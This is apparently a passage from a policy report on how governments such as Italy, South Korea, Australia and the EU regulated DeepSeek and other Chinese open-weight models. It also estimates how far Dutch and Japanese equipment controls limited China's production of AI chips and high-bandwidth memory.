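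Timing may have mattered as well. When the Garante wrote to DeepSeek, the company's app had just become a worldwide hit and its website was limiting registrations, which the company blamed on large-scale attacks. DeepSeek may not have had anyone who knew European law. And because it had no base in the EU, each national authority could pursue it separately. Satisfying the Garante would not have resolved the investigations that Christakis and Raj list in twelve other EU countries, whereas in Korea one agreement brought the app back.

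The Italian order may still have influenced DeepSeek. By 14 February 2025, two weeks after the order, the company had added a section on European users to its privacy policy. A December version gives legal bases for its uses of data and states that it stores the data in China. These changes address some of the Garante's complaints, but a dozen other authorities were making similar ones.

### Bans on government devices

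Taiwan and Australia relied on their authority over their own computer systems. In early February 2025, Taiwan barred government departments from using DeepSeek's AI service, citing security, and Australia banned it from all government devices. Australia's Department of Home Affairs issued the ban as a direction under the Protective Security Policy Framework, the security rules that bind federal agencies. Japan, Canada, the Netherlands, Denmark, Belgium, the Czech Republic and South Korea also restricted the app on official devices.

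These governments wanted to keep official information off servers in China, and an agency can do much of that without DeepSeek's cooperation by blocking its website and removing its app. They hurried because staff could start using the chatbot before it was blocked. Pentagon staff had used it for about two days before the department blocked it in January 2025.

For the same reason, the bans gave DeepSeek nothing to negotiate about. It could not get back onto an Australian official's phone by changing its privacy policy, and it lost no revenue from that official because the chatbot is free. The bans could do DeepSeek more harm if other organisations copied them. The University of Idaho, for example, introduced a ban to meet requirements from the US Department of Energy, which funds research. But DeepSeek would lose no revenue from organisations that had never paid it.

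The United States began with bans by individual agencies. The Navy told its members on 24 January 2025 not to use DeepSeek's models "in any capacity", a few days before Italy acted, and NASA followed on 31 January. A wider order, made public in October 2026, required civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems on national security grounds, according to Blasting News' *USA blocca DeepSeek AI per sicurezza nazionale* (2026).

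Like the Australian and Taiwanese bans of about 20 months earlier, the American order limits what officials may use and gives DeepSeek no way to regain access by making its models safer. But it protects a much larger government, and American companies that sell to federal agencies may decide to avoid DeepSeek too.

### Did fewer people use DeepSeek?

The restrictions did not stop DeepSeek from growing worldwide. Christakis and Raj report that downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after the company released R1. They also cite Microsoft researchers, who estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba, 43% in Russia, and between 11% and 18% in parts of Africa.

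DeepSeek's share stayed low in Western countries. The regulators, whom Christakis and Raj credit with this, may have helped, but people in those countries could also choose from several good American chatbots. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Belarus, Cuba or Russia, so DeepSeek had less competition in the places where it did best. The Western average therefore doesn't show how much of the low share was due to the bans and how much to competition. Comparing Italy, where the app had left the stores, with Germany, where it had not, would be a better test.

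About 1.2 million people in South Korea were using DeepSeek on smartphones in late January 2025. The suspension let all of them keep the app, so it could reduce use only by stopping new people from downloading it for ten weeks, and they could still use the website. If use fell that spring, the suspension or fading excitement over R1 might have been the cause. A much steeper fall in Korea than in similar countries without a suspension would be stronger evidence that the suspension reduced use.

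Christakis and Raj also point out that keeping DeepSeek small in Europe may leave Europeans more dependent on American AI. A European government that worries about both American and Chinese technology companies might not count a drop in DeepSeek's use as a clear success.

Even a large drop would have put little financial pressure on DeepSeek, because the chatbot is free and the company then relied very little on customer revenue. DeepSeek told AGCM that it did not advertise in Italy.

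### Did the models change?

Most of the changes regulators obtained from DeepSeek concern the service around the model. In South Korea, DeepSeek provided a policy in Korean and stopped sending users' prompts to Volcano. In Italy, it added a warning in Italian. These changes can protect people, but none required DeepSeek to retrain a model.

The Korean opt-out comes closer, because it affects what DeepSeek trains on. If someone opts out, their prompts should not be used to train later models, and the Korean commission wanted DeepSeek to show that the setting worked. But DeepSeek also trains on public material from the web, and one person's opt-out would make no noticeable difference to what a model can do. By January 2026, DeepSeek's policy still did not clearly offer Europeans an opt-out specifically for training, according to Christakis and Raj.

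The Italian competition case is the only one of these in which DeepSeek made a binding promise about its models, which was to reduce hallucinations. AGCM called this promise particularly important, although it thought the warnings and translations would have been enough to settle the case. AGCM can fine DeepSeek up to €10 million if it breaks its commitments, and suspend its business for up to 30 days if it does so repeatedly.

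DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), which sets out the commitments, describes measures at three stages. Before the main training, DeepSeek filters unreliable material out of the data. It then trains the model further on questions with carefully chosen answers, and uses a second model to score its responses and penalise false ones. In service, the model can search the web for current information and favours authoritative sources.

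DeepSeek had already done much of this. According to the document, it "has built" the questions and answers, "has optimised" the scoring model and "has implemented" the approach to web search. The new elements are workshops to teach its staff about Italian consumer law, followed by an additional set of questions and answers aimed at hallucinations that might break that law. DeepSeek did not say how often its models hallucinated or how much it would reduce the rate. AGCM's announcement in April 2026 gives no figures either.

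DeepSeek also had its own reasons to do this work. Users prefer accurate chatbots, and DeepSeek told AGCM that it was already continually improving its training data. To show that Italy had influenced the models, AGCM would need evidence that the additional questions and answers existed and that a later model hallucinated less because of them. The warnings did not depend on a ban either, since the French developer Mistral also agreed to warn its users when it settled a similar case with AGCM.

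None of the restrictions is known to have delayed a model release. DeepSeek published an updated V3 on 24 March 2025, during the Korean suspension, and an updated R1 on 28 May, the same day it told the Greek authority about its new representative. None of the regulators reports a delay, though DeepSeek might have released both models sooner if the regulators had not questioned it.

There is also no sign that DeepSeek tested its models more carefully for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. The regulators had not asked it to. The Garante and the Korean commission were enforcing privacy law, AGCM was enforcing consumer law, and the governments that banned the app from official devices were protecting their own information.

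The Korean commission does have one direct power over models, which is to order their deletion. In a case about the payment service Kakao Pay, it ruled that a transfer of data to China was illegal and ordered the deletion of a model on those grounds, according to IAPP. In DeepSeek's case, it asked only for the deletion of the prompts. An order to delete R1 would not have removed it from circulation, because DeepSeek had already published the weights.

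## Can a state regulate a model that anyone can download?

Italy's order of January 2025 bound DeepSeek, but not the people and companies that had copies of its model. Suppose an Italian insurer wanted a chatbot for its staff the following month. DeepSeek had released R1's weights under a permissive licence, so the insurer could run the model on its own servers or pay a cloud company in Europe or America to run it. It could also use a version that another developer had trained further, perhaps to write better Italian. DeepSeek would not receive the insurer's data in any of these cases.

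Running a downloaded model on a local server solves the problem of data going to China, which was one of the Italian regulator's main complaints. Governments' other worries are about the model itself, which is the same wherever it runs. If a lab has trained a model to avoid subjects that Chinese censors dislike, the model will avoid them on a server in Milan too, unless someone retrains it. A model that tends to write insecure code will also do so there.

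Misuse may even become harder to stop. A lab that runs a model for its users can see what they ask and close the account of someone who seems to be planning an attack. It can't do this when the model runs on someone else's computer, where the user can also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Blocking an app also does little to address two concerns European officials had in 2025. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek*, they feared that R1's success would tempt other companies to skimp on safety to release similar models quickly, and that Beijing might use R1 for surveillance or military purposes.

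### How many people use Chinese open models?

Nobody knows how widely downloadable models are used, because people can run them on their own machines without telling anyone. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) collects the best available substitutes for usage data, mostly from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all downloads from the site between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than the 15.8% for American developers. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models. But downloads don't measure how many people use a model, because a company may download it once and serve it to a million customers, or download it a hundred times for automated tests. The count also doesn't show which country users are in, so the Italian or Korean government can't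 use it to work out how many of its citizens use Qwen.

Derivatives show which models developers choose to build on. In September 2025, 63% of the new derivatives on Hugging Face were built on Chinese models. But many derivatives are experiments that hardly anyone uses, and companies often keep their own versions private.

Routing services such as OpenRouter measure actual use. Z.ai's anonymous trial in August used 62 trillion tokens, which shows that a Chinese model can attract a lot of traffic quickly, but developers were trying out something new, so the figure may be a poor guide to normal demand. Routing services also don't count anyone who runs a model privately or buys it directly from a cloud company.

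Some companies say they switched to Chinese models to cut costs. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (Zhang Ying, 2026), a commentary on European law for Chinese AI companies, reports that the software firm Lindy cut the cost of running its models by about 95% when it moved from Claude to DeepSeek V4. The Estonian firm Floxy saved about 92% with an older DeepSeek model. Siemens has built Qwen into its software for managing industrial products. Companies like these would have a strong reason to object if their governments made Chinese models unavailable.

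### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which applies in all 27 member states, puts duties on any developer that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Under European Commission guidelines (2025), offering a model as a direct download, even for free, counts as supplying it if the developer does so as part of its business. The Act can therefore still apply to a lab that publishes its model's weights.

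The basic duties are mostly paperwork. A developer must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A foreign developer must also appoint a representative in the EU. Developers that release a model under a genuinely free licence are exempt from some of these duties, including appointing a representative, but BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* notes that they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the training summary. Kimi K3 may not qualify for the exemption, because its licence requires large hosts to negotiate separately with Moonshot.

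Developers have many more obligations if their models pose "systemic risk", meaning the models are among the most capable and could do serious harm on a large scale. Even if they release a model under a free licence, they must test how it behaves under attack, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Of all the measures covered so far, these obligations come closest to regulating how safely a lab builds and releases a model.

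The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single calculations, to train a model. A common rule of thumb for the total is

6 × parameters used for each token × training tokens.

Many Chinese models use only a small part of their parameters for any one token, which saves compute. A model that used 50 billion parameters per token would cross the EU's compute threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens. A lab that trains a powerful model with less compute may stay below the threshold, but the Commission can still put the model in the high-risk class because of what it can do.

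The law also requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which will often be before training starts. If Moonshot planned to offer such a model in Europe, it would have to tell the Commission before anyone could download it.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, and order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the EU market (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

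A €15 million fine would be more than twice DeepSeek's 2025 revenue, but very little compared with the billions it has since raised. The Commission might also find the fine as hard to collect as Italy would. Alibaba has more to fear, because it has business in Europe that it would want to protect, and a 3% fine would come to billions of dollars if the Commission counted the whole group's turnover.

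Before giving an order, the Commission normally talks to the developer and can accept commitments from it, which then become binding. Italy's competition authority got commitments from DeepSeek in much the same way.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law has been in force since 22 January 2026. It also applies to foreign companies whose AI affects users in the country, but its requirements are lighter. Its safety duties begin at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The model in the example above would need about 330 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold. Above it, a company may have to manage risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry.

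Foreign companies must appoint a Korean representative if they meet any of three size tests. The US International Trade Administration lists these as total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or an average of one million daily users in South Korea. Kabar's *S. Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law* names only OpenAI and Google as meeting them. Alibaba and ByteDance easily pass the total revenue test, so they may be missing because neither counted as offering AI services in South Korea. Z.ai could pass the same test in 2027 if its sales hold up.

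| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026, with most fines deferred for at least a year |
| Compute threshold for extra safety duties | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Who needs a local representative | Foreign developers, except those of free models without systemic risk | Foreign companies above a revenue or user threshold |
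| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

A $20,000 fine would not change any frontier lab's plans. A local representative may matter more, since DeepSeek's dealings with the Korean privacy regulator went fairly smoothly once it had one.

### Have Chinese labs complied?

There is little sign that Chinese labs are complying with the EU's AI rules. The EU has a voluntary code of practice that developers can sign to show how they meet their duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but no Chinese lab. This does not prove that the Chinese labs broke the law, because a developer can comply in other ways, and Meta had not signed either. Chinese labs also did not sign a second code, on labelling AI-generated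 content. About 190 organisations did, and Zhang names the computer maker Lenovo as the only Chinese company among them.

A review described by EuroProspects found that 88% of the Chinese open models it examined were available in the EU, but that only 12% of the models came with basic information about their training data. The review predates enforcement of the Act, and the developers of some older models may have until 2027 to comply. Still, publishing a summary of training data is one of the easiest duties in the Act, so a lab that had not done this would probably not have done the more demanding safety work either.

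The Commission began enforcing the rules on 24 August 2026, when it sent its first formal requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain their security and safety practices, and more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the copyright questions went to developers that had not published the training summary or had ignored informal requests.

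Some Chinese labs seem to fit that description and may well have been among the 30, but the Commission did not publish the list. In October, after AI agents had carried out several cyberattacks, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. By early December there was no public report of a fine or formal order against a Chinese lab under either law. The Commission had held its powers for only four months, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its model evaluation unit had just 36 staff when those powers took effect.

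### Who else can a government regulate?

If a Chinese lab ignores the law, a government can instead enforce it through companies that operate in its jurisdiction. Cloud hosts are the most important of these, because few organisations can run the largest models themselves. A European regulator that ordered a model off the market could expect hosts with European offices to stop offering it, even if the lab never replied. The regulator could not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

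But the biggest hosts are American, so the US government can do much more with this power than Italy or South Korea can. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. More than 230 technology companies and organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter against broad restrictions. If the administration went ahead, European customers of American clouds might lose access to Kimi or Qwen too.

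A middle power can more easily regulate companies that build a model into their products. Siemens has to follow EU rules on its own AI features, such as telling people when they are talking to a machine, even if the underlying model is free. It could also have to take on the developer's duties. The law firm Freshfields explains that a developer generally remains responsible when another company brings its model into the EU inside a product, unless the developer clearly excluded such use. A Chinese lab could therefore write "not for use in the EU" into its licence and leave duties such as testing to its customers.

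App stores are less promising for now, since Apple and Google kept DeepSeek's app in their stores despite Berlin's notices. Public procurement is simpler because the government is the customer. Sharma points out that every restriction on Chinese models that the US Congress has enacted works through government purchasing. A middle power could refuse to buy any service built on a model that lacks a published safety test. This rule would cover downloaded weights as well as the lab's own app, but only in the public sector.

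### Would hosts drop the model before the lab changed it?

Developers that release their weights for free would often ignore a rule imposed on the companies that host their models. Suppose that the EU required cloud hosts to obtain a safety report from the developer of every model they offer. If DeepSeek didn't provide one within a few weeks, a host could remove DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek would lose little, because it collects no fee when others host its weights. European customers would switch to another model, and DeepSeek could release its next one as planned. Christakis and Raj draw a similar conclusion from DeepSeek's first year, in which the company grew quickly while treating Western markets as optional.

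The objection is weaker for labs that want hosts to pay them. If Moonshot gets the revenue-sharing deals it wants, it will lose money whenever one of those hosts drops Kimi in Europe. Alibaba gives Qwen away partly to win customers for its own cloud, so it could lose a customer like Siemens by refusing to provide documents. Either company might reasonably decide that a safety report is worth writing. Retraining a model or delaying its release would cost more, and neither company has publicly done either because of these laws.

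Hosts and governments can also do some of the safety work without the lab, because anyone who has the weights can test them. The Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow checked DeepSeek models against the AI Act's requirements and found shortcomings, though the models did well at avoiding toxic language. A host could then retrain the model or add filters before offering it to, for example, hospitals. This would make the hospitals safer without any change at DeepSeek, and other people could still use the original.

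Beijing could make all of this less relevant, because it is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of Chinese labs' most advanced models. Zhang suspects that some labs avoid European commitments partly because promoting their open models in Europe could hasten such controls. If Beijing stopped the releases, the copies already abroad would gradually become outdated, and foreigners who wanted the newest Chinese models would have to use the labs' own apps and APIs. Foreign governments could block or set conditions on that access much more effectively than on the use of a downloaded file.

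## How far have Dutch and Japanese equipment controls cut China's supply of AI chips?

A government cannot take back a model that a lab has already published, but the lab needs chips to train the next one. Most of the best AI chips are made in Taiwan, and American rules stop Chinese buyers from getting many of them. China is trying to make its own with machines from a few companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

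The Dutch refusal to allow exports of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China has probably limited Chinese chipmaking more than anything else a middle power has done. Later Dutch and Japanese rules also covered some older machines, but Chinese chipmakers had already bought many of them.

### How chipmakers print an AI chip

To make chips, a factory coats a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across, with a light-sensitive material. It then shines light onto the wafer through a mask that carries part of the circuit pattern, a step called lithography. Other machines remove or add material according to the pattern, and the factory starts on the next layer. A modern 7-nanometre (nm) chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. "7 nm" is a trade name for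 a generation of chips, and lower numbers mean newer generations.

The factory finally cuts the wafer into dies, rectangular pieces that each hold one circuit. An AI processor combines one or more dies with memory chips.

The Dutch government gazette gives a standard formula for the finest detail a machine can print, in Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023):

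smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine can focus. In air it cannot exceed 1, so a deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine using 193 nm light cannot print anything finer than about 48 nm in one exposure. Immersion DUV machines put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to about 1.35 and lowers the limit to about 36 nm.

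Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nm. With an aperture of 0.33, which is typical of EUV machines, the limit falls to about 10 nm. But EUV light is hard to produce and control. A laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin every second to generate it, and mirrors have to guide it because almost every material absorbs it. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which cost $150 million to $400 million each.

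A chipmaker without EUV can use multi-patterning, which prints some of a layer's lines in one exposure and the rest between them in another. The most demanding layers may need four exposures. Each exposure must line up with the previous ones to within a couple of nanometres, and each adds to the risk of ruining the wafer. AEI estimates that Chinese factories need one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC does with EUV.

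SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, accepted these costs and sold 7 nm chips in 2022. AEI cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process, which is harder still, costs 40–50% more than TSMC's and that as few as 20% of the dies may work.

### What the Netherlands and Japan restricted

In July 2019 the American government persuaded the Dutch to cancel a licence to sell EUV equipment to SMIC, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which cites Reuters. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*, write that no EUV machine has gone to China since then.

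The United States imposed much broader controls on chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and wanted the Netherlands and Japan to follow. Officials from the three countries reportedly reached an informal understanding in Washington in January 2023. They did not publish its terms, though the rules that the Dutch and Japanese governments then adopted are public.

| In force | Government | What newly required a licence |
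|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of equipment: 11 for depositing material, 4 for lithography, 3 for etching, 3 for cleaning, 1 for heat treatment and 1 for inspection |
| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | The most precise immersion DUV machines and some deposition equipment |
| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | Somewhat less precise immersion DUV machines |
| 8 September 2024 | Japan | Some electron microscopes and chip designs, with revised thresholds for equipment already on the list |
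| 1 April 2025 | Netherlands | Measuring and inspection equipment, upgrades that speed up immersion machines, and some lithography software |

None of these rules formally singles out China. The list that Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry published in May 2023 applies to exports to all destinations, as CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* points out. But exporters need an individual permit to ship to China, while shipments to 42 other countries and regions qualify for a simpler procedure, according to Jiji Press's *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023).

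The Dutch rules also allow for sales. The government assesses each application separately and does not regard the measure as an export ban, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). The number of machines on the list is therefore a poor guide to how many the Netherlands kept out of China.

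### How Chinese chipmakers used the gaps

The Dutch rules sort immersion machines by overlay, which measures how accurately a machine places a new pattern over an existing one. Overlay is a sensible test because multi-patterning depends on alignment. The 2023 rule covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. Machines between 1.50 and 2.40 nm needed no Dutch licence until a year later, when Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) added them because they too could help make advanced chips.

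The Dutch trade minister wanted the first rule to be narrow. In a March 2023 letter to parliament, the minister said the government had chosen the controls "surgically" to avoid disrupting trade (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, 2023). ASML said the same day that it did not expect a material effect (*Statement regarding additional export controls*, 2023). The government expected only 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year afterwards.

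Chinese chipmakers also had almost six months' warning between the minister's letter and the first rule taking effect. The Dutch government published the final text two months before it took effect so that companies could adapt (*Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023), which also gave Chinese buyers two months to place orders. AEI describes a two-year window for stockpiling that began with the American controls of October 2022.

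There is good evidence that they used it. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another equipment maker, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" everything they had bought. CSIS concludes that many machines had probably not yet been installed. When the Netherlands extended its rule that September, the change took effect one day after publication. Officially, the short notice was meant to limit harm to the industry, but it also gave Chinese buyers no time for last-minute orders.

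A chipmaker can also improve an older machine after delivery. The Netherlands began to control such upgrades only in 2025, when the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2025) required a licence for equipment that raises the number of wafers an immersion machine handles per hour by at least 1%.

The United States also restricts equipment sales to companies on its Entity List and to factories that make advanced chips. By late 2024, Japan and the Netherlands had broadly matched the American limits on types of machine, but not these limits on buyers and uses, according to *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024).

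The American limits were easy to get around too. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC factories joined by an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. One was on the Entity List, and the other could import equipment for older chips. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI processors, had built a network of chip factories that often worked the same way. Patel and colleagues estimate that this network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024. More than half of its equipment came from American companies, so the Netherlands and Japan could not have stopped the build-up alone.

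### What could 90 machines make?

AEI uses ASML's sales to estimate how many advanced chips Chinese factories could print. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024. Chinese buyers accounted for about 70% of its immersion sales, which suggests they received about 90.

A typical model can expose at least 275 wafers an hour. If it ran for all 8,760 hours of the year, it would make about 2.4 million passes, where one pass means exposing one wafer once. All 90 machines could therefore make

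90 × 2.4 million = 216 million passes a year.

The next step is to work out how many passes one 7 nm wafer needs. AEI gives more than 80 lithography steps, of which about a dozen need two to four exposures. With exactly 80 steps and 12 demanding layers, the total is between

68 + (12 × 2) = 92 and 68 + (12 × 4) = 116 passes.

Dividing 216 million by these figures gives between 1.9 million and 2.3 million wafers a year. AEI's own estimate is "several million", which is possible if factories print the coarser layers on cheaper machines without immersion. If only half of the passes needed immersion, the same 90 machines could process about four million wafers a year.

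Either figure is far more than Huawei needs. AEI reports that Huawei was aiming for 1.6 million dies in 2026. If 60 large dies fit on a wafer and only 20% of them work (AEI's low-end yield for the harder 5 nm process), each wafer supplies 12 good dies and Huawei needs about 133,000 wafers. That is 6–7% of what the machines from a single year could process in theory, and China has several hundred immersion machines in total.

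In practice, Chinese factories process far fewer advanced wafers. In September 2025, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It called this estimate conservative. The 2025 figure amounts to 540,000 wafers a year, roughly a quarter of the theoretical output of the 90 machines.

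No factory runs a machine all year without a break, because staff have to stop it for maintenance and adjustments, and delays with other equipment can leave it idle. Some of the 90 machines may have spent months in storage. Many others print older chips, used in products such as cars and household appliances, and Chinese companies have been expanding production of these chips quickly. SMIC's advanced lines also make processors for Huawei's phones.

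But even this lower capacity looks sufficient for Huawei's AI processors, which SemiAnalysis thinks need at most 20,000 wafers a month. If SMIC used all its advanced capacity for these processors, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. However, Huawei also needs memory to turn the dies into AI processors it can sell.

### High-bandwidth memory

For each new token a chatbot writes, its processor has to read a large part of the model's parameters from memory. Ordinary memory is too slow for this. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies placed next to the processor, with a very large number of connections between them.

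Huawei's Ascend 910C has eight of these stacks, according to *Escape Velocity*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum. Together they hold 128 gigabytes and deliver 3.2 terabytes a second, so the processor can read its whole memory 25 times a second. If it had to do so for every token, it could generate at most 25 tokens a second in a single conversation, no matter how fast it could calculate.

South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and American export controls restrict its sale to China. A shortage of this memory can leave Huawei with dies it cannot use. If Huawei had enough dies for two million processors but enough memory for only 600,000, it could finish only 600,000, and another hundred lithography machines would not increase that number.

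Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, considers HBM the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. It estimates that Nvidia had access to 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and forecasts that the gap will narrow to 11 times in 2028. Nvidia will also get about nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte by then. The two gaps multiply, so Huawei would produce roughly 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028 if it relied on Chinese memory alone.

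Smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would help Huawei but would not close its gap with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China itself supplied in 2028, it could reach about 11% of Nvidia's output.

Futurum is more optimistic about China. It says the Chinese memory maker CXMT is shipping HBM equivalent to a type that South Korea's SK Hynix sold in volume in 2024, and plans the next generation for 2027. Both could be right, because a company can be one generation behind in technology and much further behind in quantity.

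### How many AI chips does China make?

China will make only 1–2% as many AI chips as American companies in 2026, according to a widely used estimate in *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a guide by the AI policy think tank IAPS. The guide doesn't explain the calculation. AEI gives the same percentage for a different quantity, China's "capacity" compared with that of the American-led chip industry.

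IAPS's 2% figure probably compares computing power, which gives a powerful Nvidia chip much more weight than a weak Chinese one. It can hardly be a count of chips. Chinese companies shipped about 1.65 million AI processors in 2025, according to data from the market research firm IDC reported by Tom's Hardware. For that to be 2% of the American total, American companies would have had to sell more than 80 million.

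Analysts often make such comparisons in "H100-equivalents". A chip's value in this unit is its peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, so a chip two-thirds as fast counts as 0.67. The measure leaves out memory, which can limit a chip's performance in practice.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, a paper from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage falls even though the paper assumes Huawei will increase production from 800,000 processors in 2025 to two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, because Nvidia is also making more chips and better ones. Those production assumptions are generous, so the 4% for 2026 is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. It also compares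 one Chinese company with one American company, whereas the IAPS figure covers all of them.

Estimates of how many processors Huawei made in 2025 vary by a factor of about four:

- Tom's Hardware gives 200,000 to 300,000 high-end chips, a figure that the Council on Foreign Relations took from SemiAnalysis.
- Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, expected 400,000 processors from the Ascend range, with plans for more than a million in 2026.
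- IDC counted about 812,000 cards shipped in China.

Part of the difference comes from what each source counts. A count of all cards includes weaker models that a count of high-end chips leaves out. Shipments can also include processors that Huawei assembled from dies made much earlier. "Chip" can mean either a single die or a finished processor. The 910C contains two logic dies, so the 1.6 million dies in Huawei's target for 2026 would make no more than 800,000 of them.

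The research firm Bernstein expects Chinese companies to supply 55% of the AI chips used in China by 2027, up from 17% in 2023, and more than the country needs by 2028, according to Forkast. This could happen while China still made only a few per cent as much computing power as the United States, because the Chinese market is small when measured in computing power. Epoch AI found in a separate count that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, even with their imported chips included.

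In 2026 Huawei was still selling every AI chip it could make. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that the company expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors, up from $7.5 billion the year before, and that Chinese factories could barely keep up. In September Huawei admitted that supply could not meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

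### How much of the shortage is due to the Netherlands and Japan?

Several governments and companies restricted Chinese chipmaking at about the same time, and analysts usually credit the result to all of them together. The Council on Foreign Relations, for example, says that American and allied equipment controls have left SMIC stuck at 7 nm. The controls' effects can still be partly separated by looking at which part of an AI processor each one affects.

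The EUV ban limits how good the dies can be, but it doesn't explain why SMIC took so long to reach 7 nm. TSMC did so in 2018, also without EUV, and Patel and colleagues put SMIC about five years behind. TSMC then used EUV to reach 5 nm in 2020, and SMIC could not do the same. SMIC might have needed years to learn to use EUV machines even if it had them, but without them each further step costs more and wastes more wafers.

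Although the Netherlands acted at American request, it can claim much of the credit for this limit because no other country could have supplied the machines. The ban may also matter more over time. Epoch AI expects the main limit on Huawei to start shifting from memory to the performance of each chip by 2028, and newer production methods help most with performance.

The Dutch rules on immersion machines have probably had a smaller effect so far. SMIC seems to have more than enough capacity for the AI dies Huawei can use, and it built that capacity partly with machines bought before the rules covered them. The rules could matter more once China has enough memory and wants to expand its advanced factories.

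Japan's contribution is the hardest to judge. Most of the equipment on its control list is for deposition, etching and cleaning, which a factory does between exposures, and American companies make competing machines. Japan's controls made the American rules harder to evade, because SMIC could otherwise have bought some of the equipment that the United States was withholding from Japanese companies instead. But sales by Japan's two largest equipment makers, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, still grew faster in China than elsewhere between 2016 and 2024, according to CSIS. Chinese factories could keep buying older types of equipment from them.

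Dies made in Taiwan greatly increased China's supply of AI chips in 2025. AEI says that most of the roughly 800,000 processors Huawei reportedly shipped that year used stockpiled dies that TSMC had made before American sanctions took effect. Huawei had obtained some TSMC wafers through other Chinese companies, including the chip designer Sophgo. The 2025 shipments are therefore a poor measure of what SMIC can produce with Dutch and Japanese machines. As the Taiwanese dies run out, Huawei has to rely on SMIC, so its output in 2026 and 2027 will be a better test of the equipment controls.

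The memory shortage comes mainly from American rules on HBM, which is made largely by South Korean companies. Equipment controls may add to the shortage, since CXMT needs foreign machines to make HBM. This overlap is one reason it is hard to estimate how much of the shortage is due to Dutch or Japanese controls.

### Did the controls help Chinese toolmakers?

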